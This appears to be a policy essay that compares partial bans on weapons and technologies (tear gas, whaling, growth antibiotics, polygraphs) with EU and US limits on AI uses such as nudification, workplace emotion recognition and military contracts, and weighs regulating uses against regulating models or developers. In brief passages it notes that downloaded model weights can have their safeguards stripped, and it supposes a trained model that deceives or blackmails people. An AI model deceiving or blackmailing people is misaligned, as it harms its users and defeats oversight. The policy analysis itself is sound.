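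Bans with exceptions may still work, although this evidence seems to count against them. The land mine ban forbids the weapon in all circumstances, but Scharre and Lamberth also call the chemical weapons ban complete, even though police may use tear gas. They count the ban on expanding bullets as largely successful too. They write that limiting civilian use "was not necessary for the bans to succeed" for the industrial technologies that governments tried to keep out of war. So the boundary between war and civilian life often held, while boundaries drawn inside war collapsed. A total ban on using gas in war leaves soldiers no decision to make, whereas the limits on submarine warfare required captains to judge every ship.

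They judged the chemical weapons ban favourably in October 2022, a few months before Ukraine's count of gas attacks begins. Their verdict would probably be less favourable now.

Scharre and Lamberth also count the 1963 nuclear test ban as a successful ban limited by domain. It prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left them legal underground. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) explains why underground tests were exempt. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so a full ban would have required on-site inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed, so the treaty did not cover underground tests, which were the hardest to detect.

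A better version of the first premise is that a lawful supply makes the forbidden use possible. Whether that use happens depends on other factors, which the five features are meant to capture.

### The older bans on the five features

In this table, 0 means a feature is absent or weak, 1 means it is partly present, and 2 means it is strong. The table includes the polygraph law as an extra check.

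| Forbidden use | Same body | Same product | Stated purpose | Hard to see | Pays | Total | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding bullets in war | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | No proven violations by 2003 |
| Polygraphs by private employers | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | About 85 percent of tests ended |
| Tear gas in war | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | Repeated use in Ukraine, on an uncertain scale |
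| Antibiotics for growth | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 8 | Extra treatment offset the whole fall in the Netherlands and under half of it in Denmark |
| Commercial whaling | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 9 | Japan's research catch peaked at about 45 percent of its 1986 catch |
| Spyware against activists | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 | At least one approved customer did it; the total is unknown |

Expanding bullets get 1 for "same product" because police ammunition fits an army's pistols but not its rifles. Whaling gets 1 for "hard to see" because Japan reported how many whales it killed, and only its motive was in doubt. Polygraphs get 0 for "pays" because employers could switch to cheaper paper tests.

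The totals fit the outcomes fairly well, but that is weak evidence for the theory because whoever assigns the scores already knows how each ban turned out. The outcomes are also measured in different units, and where they can be compared, their order doesn't fully match the scores. Whaling has a higher score than growth promoters, yet Japan never got back to half its old catch, while Dutch farms replaced all of their growth promoters by weight.

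There is a mathematical problem too. Suppose the outcome is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant:

Continued use = *a* + *b*₁*f*₁ + *b*₂*f*₂ + *b*₃*f*₃ + *b*₄*f*₄ + *b*₅*f*₅

Each *f* is a feature's score from the table, and each *b* is that feature's weight. The equation has six unknowns and the table has six cases, so with these scores, some set of weights would fit any outcomes perfectly. The table therefore cannot show which features matter, or whether any do.

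Comparisons are more informative when most features stay the same. Prescription antibiotics replaced a smaller share of the growth promoters in Denmark, which had capped vets' profits on antibiotics, than in the Netherlands. This suggests that "pays" matters, although Danish farmers also gave up growth promoters earlier and more willingly. Tear gas allows a comparison for "same product". Turkey accepted that it could not keep tear gas mortar rounds, which no police force needs, but a tear gas hand grenade that suits both police and soldiers is much harder to object to before someone uses it.

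The nuclear test ban suggests that "same body" and "same product" matter less than the other criteria. It would score 2 on each, because the same governments tested the same bombs in the atmosphere and underground. But the ban depended on where a test took place instead of its purpose, atmospheric tests were hard to hide, and governments that could test underground had less reason to cheat.

Earlier research on arms control also supports some of the features more than others. Scharre and Lamberth describe lists of factors by the scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who both treat a weapon's military effectiveness as probably the most important factor. This is close to "pays". Scharre and Lamberth add that governments need clear rules and some way to see whether others are complying, which roughly matches "stated purpose" and "hard to see". Their main criteria have no equivalent of "same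 body" or "same product".

They also conclude that bans on new technologies do better when they address what a weapon is intended to do than when they specify technical details that soon change. Their example is the 1995 ban on lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, which still allows lasers that dazzle them temporarily. This finding conflicts with the list less than it seems to, because an inspector can examine what a laser was designed to do. A farmer's reason for buying an antibiotic, or a manager's reason for opening a file of stress scores, leaves much less evidence.

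The list also omits factors that may have mattered more than any it includes. Scharre and Lamberth think that fear of retaliation, rather than law, mainly restrains armies during a war. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which compares AI governance with arms control, points out that a powerful taboo surrounds chemical and biological weapons, and that conventional weapons can do most of what they do. An employer who secretly rates employees' emotions need not fear retaliation in kind, and no comparable taboo exists. If these factors explain much of the success of weapons bans, AI bans with the same scores on the list will do worse than those bans did.

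### How far AI resembles the older cases

A hosted AI model runs on the supplier's computers, so the supplier keeps control of it while customers use it, whereas a grenade maker loses control of the weapon on delivery. The supplier can record each request, notice a suspicious pattern and close the account. In principle, this could make forbidden use easier to detect than in almost any of the older cases.

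A record of requests often doesn't show why somebody made them, and whether the customer is a call centre or an army, the supplier may have little freedom to find out.

Downloaded models are worse than grenades in this respect. Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers of openly released models often cannot monitor how people use them. Anyone with a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can also remove its safeguards, often with very little computing power. An army has to buy more grenades once it has used them, while a model can be used repeatedly and costs almost nothing to copy. So the premise that AI shares the five features is roughly right for downloaded models, but for hosted ones it depends on how much of their use the supplier can see.

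#### The cost of watching

Better monitoring can also create problems. Daley imagines an agreement under which the United States and China would declare their largest AI training runs to each other. Inspections to verify compliance could also reveal military or commercial secrets, so each side would restrict access. That would leave doubts about compliance, which domestic opponents could use to demand stricter checks, and stricter checks would expose more secrets. AI worsens the problem because it can infer more from the same data.

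A call centre has a similar problem, because proving that nobody scores its agents' emotions might mean handing over recordings of its customers. Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means that a check should reveal whether somebody complied and as little else as possible. Voice-scoring software could, for example, keep a tamper-proof record of which side of each call it scored, without keeping the conversation. Daley admits that nobody knows whether this can work against a hostile government, but a call centre is much easier to check.

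#### The nuclear comparison

Most research that uses past weapons to think about AI looks at nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 such works. Critics of the comparison object that AI is a general-purpose technology, that software is hard to detect, that private companies lead its development, and that governments do not agree about the risks. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the cases differ, because we learn something by finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. She also reports a caution from this literature that applies just as much to whaling and tear gas, which is that nobody can rerun history without the ban to see what would have happened.

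*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) defends the nuclear comparison on the grounds that the danger is of a similar size, that the Cold War produced the longest record of rivals checking on each other, and that AI researchers already know the basic ideas. It accepts that chemical weapons treaties offer insights into particular aspects of AI governance, but leaves them out to keep its argument cohesive.

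That omission matters for bans on particular uses. Nuclear controls rely heavily on a scarce material, since nobody can build a bomb without plutonium or enriched uranium. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has no equivalent. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of them to China despite export controls. But *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) concludes that, with enough preparation, checking hardware to enforce rules on very large training runs would mostly pose problems that nuclear inspectors have already solved.

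Even if both are right about chips, their conclusions don't extend to how AI is used. A perfect count of every chip in Europe would not show whether a call centre was scoring its customers or its staff. Tear gas and antibiotics are better guides to the problem of telling a banned use from a legal one, because they too are cheap, common and legal for many people to have.

#### Blinding lasers and autonomous weapons

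Researchers have also disagreed about the ban on blinding lasers, a smaller precedent. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* proposed it as a model for banning fully autonomous weapons before they exist. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, replied that the proposal left out crucial differences between the two kinds of weapon.

The five features support her scepticism. Armies gave up little by renouncing blinding lasers, because a laser that dazzles an enemy for a few minutes has much the same effect in battle. They have no substitute for a weapon that can keep fighting after it loses contact with its operator. An autonomous weapon may also look exactly like one that needs a person's approval to fire.

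### Scores and predictions for the AI bans

The table below uses the same scale. Nudification has two rows because hosting makes such a difference.

| AI rule | Same body | Same product | Stated purpose | Hard to see | Pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudification ban, hosted services | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Limits on live facial recognition by police | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Ban on emotion recognition at work | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
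| Nudification ban, downloaded models | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Contract limits on military use | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 9 |

Hosted nudification services score low mainly because a regulator can test them by entering a prompt and looking at the result, without asking about anyone's purpose. Regulators can't detect someone who runs a downloaded model at home until the pictures spread.

Police can use the same cameras for banned live searches and for legal searches of the footage later. But a live search needs approval, which leaves a record, and a later search often gives the police much of what they wanted. For emotion recognition, the main uncertainty is whether employers gain anything by breaking the ban. If the scores are as unreliable as critics believe, some employers will lose interest even without enforcement.

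Military contract limits score only 1 for "pays" because the Pentagon says it has no interest in mass surveillance of Americans and, according to Wittes, does not use fully autonomous weapons. But the Pentagon has tried hard to remove the limits, which suggests the score could be too low.

The gap between hosted nudification services and the other rows is wide enough that it would remain even if readers disagreed considerably about the scores, but the differences between scores of 7, 8 and 9 mean very little.

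The argument is useful only if it could turn out to be wrong. It implies at least four predictions that somebody could check by the end of 2028:

- **Nudification.** A fixed set of test prompts will produce far fewer forbidden images on large hosted services than in early 2026, while downloadable models will produce them as easily as before. If both improve equally, hosting matters less than the scores assume.
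- **Emotion recognition.** If regulators inspect a random sample of call centres that lawfully score callers, at least one in ten will also be scoring agents illegally. A share near zero would count strongly against the argument.
- **Facial recognition.** Police will run their searches of recorded footage sooner and sooner after filming, moving towards the live searches that the law restricts. The prediction fails if the typical delay stays the same or grows.
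- **Military contracts.** The public will learn of the first serious breach of a supplier's limits from a leak, a lawsuit or a journalist. The prediction fails if a supplier discovers the breach through its own monitoring and announces it.

The figure of one in ten is a guess. The first prediction is the safest, because X restricted Grok months before the ban began. The number of fines would be a poor test of any of these predictions, because there may be few fines either when a ban works or when it is hard to enforce and nobody finds the violations.

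### Why a leaky ban may still be worth having

Even if these predictions come true, the bans may be worth keeping. Japan's whaling and private employers' use of the polygraph both fell by more than half despite gaps in the bans. The Dutch ban on growth promoters is discouraging because total antibiotic use fell lastingly only after the livestock industries and the government also targeted total use.

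Full bans on a capability are also violated, as in Ukraine's use of anti-personnel mines, but critics of a partial ban sometimes compare it with a full ban that works perfectly.

A full ban may also be impossible to get, and a government that holds out for one may end up with no ban at all. Scharre and Lamberth compare a military promise to use "no AI" with a promise in the late nineteenth century to use no industrial technology. Nobody could have said whether a civilian railway that carried troops broke that earlier promise. Narrower proposals can fail too, as Switzerland's did when it tried to limit the wounding power of all small-calibre bullets.

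Another defence is that a full ban would mean giving up benefits such as treatment for sick animals or AI models that can recognise an angry complaint.

The most convincing argument for banning emotion recognition in only some settings is that some of its harms occur only there. For example, a ban on anger scores everywhere would keep them out of decisions about pay, but so would a ban on giving them to managers.

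These defences justify some boundaries better than others. Banning an app built to undress people in images without their consent sacrifices no benefits, so the EU was right to ban the product itself. For emotion recognition, a general ban with exceptions for health and research was a realistic alternative, because the EU's data protection authorities had proposed one. A partial ban also does nothing for people outside the domain it covers, such as applicants for government jobs under the polygraph law.

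### Regulating uses, models or companies

Researchers on AI law have a similar debate about whether to regulate uses of AI or the models themselves. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for regulating uses. The same model can screen job applicants, write children's stories and draft legal documents, and each use raises different concerns. These uses share only technical features, such as the model's size or the computing power used to train it, which are weak predictors of harm. Rules for general-purpose models therefore tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

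Rules about a technology also encourage people to switch to another technology that causes the same harm. The EU regulated crops altered with recombinant DNA, a method of inserting or changing genes directly. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations. Wang and colleagues note that the resulting crops may be at least as risky as the regulated ones.

They would still allow rules about the technology under three conditions:

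1. Regulating the use is impractical.
2. The harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology.
3. The benefits of the rule outweigh its costs.

One example is a requirement that image generators filter out sexual images of real people, because such images cause harm immediately and can be made cheaply and in large numbers. Another is facial recognition, which some scholars want to ban outright. The American state and local bans cited restrict its use by public bodies, so even these cover only one domain.

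The case for regulating models depends on a few developers being much easier to supervise than millions of users. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that training the largest models required huge amounts of computing power and energy, which governments could track. The size of a training run also roughly predicted how capable the model would be, so regulators could prepare for it. But developers remain easier to supervise only as long as scale is the main source of new abilities.

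California's SB 1047 shows how quickly a training-compute threshold can start to miss capable models. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ mathematical operations, and a later amendment added a minimum training cost of $100 million. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. The same month, OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by reasoning for longer, and a smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model beat many leading models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

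Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, use this example against rules for models, but they also make the strongest case against relying on rules for uses. They have three main objections:

- Some dangers arise before anybody uses the model. If training produces a model that deceives or blackmails people, its users cannot be expected to notice, and they may be the victims.
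- Legislators cannot list in advance the uses of a technology that keeps acquiring new ones.
- Rules for uses can burden far more people. Under a bill considered in Texas, HB 1709, an employer who advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because an algorithm would decide who saw the advertisement.

Ball adds a practical objection in his own paper. If criminals used AI agents to commit 10,000 frauds in a day, the police would have to pursue each one, while the developer might have no duty to prevent the next 10,000.

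Ball and Ramakrishnan instead propose regulating the companies that develop the most advanced AI, identified, for example, by how much they spend on research. This would cover a company's security and internal use of AI as well as its products. They do not extend the proposal to narrow systems such as facial recognition, and they accept that some rules on how AI is used are justified.

The two sides therefore disagree less than they appear to. Ball and Ramakrishnan mainly worry about dangers that are much the same wherever the model runs, such as deception or help with biological weapons, which a workplace rule would not prevent. Wang and colleagues mainly worry about harms that depend on the setting, and a limit on training compute would not protect a call-centre worker from those. The complaint about paperwork in Texas is also a weaker objection to a flat ban, since an employer can comply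 with the EU's ban on emotion recognition by not using the software.

The fraud example is harder to answer because the forbidden use spreads too fast to police case by case. The EU's nudification ban deals with that problem by binding suppliers as well as forbidding a use. That would work much less well for emotion scores or surveillance, where a filter often cannot tell forbidden output from lawful output. Regulators there will depend more on records of who was scored or searched, and on employees and officials willing to report what they see.
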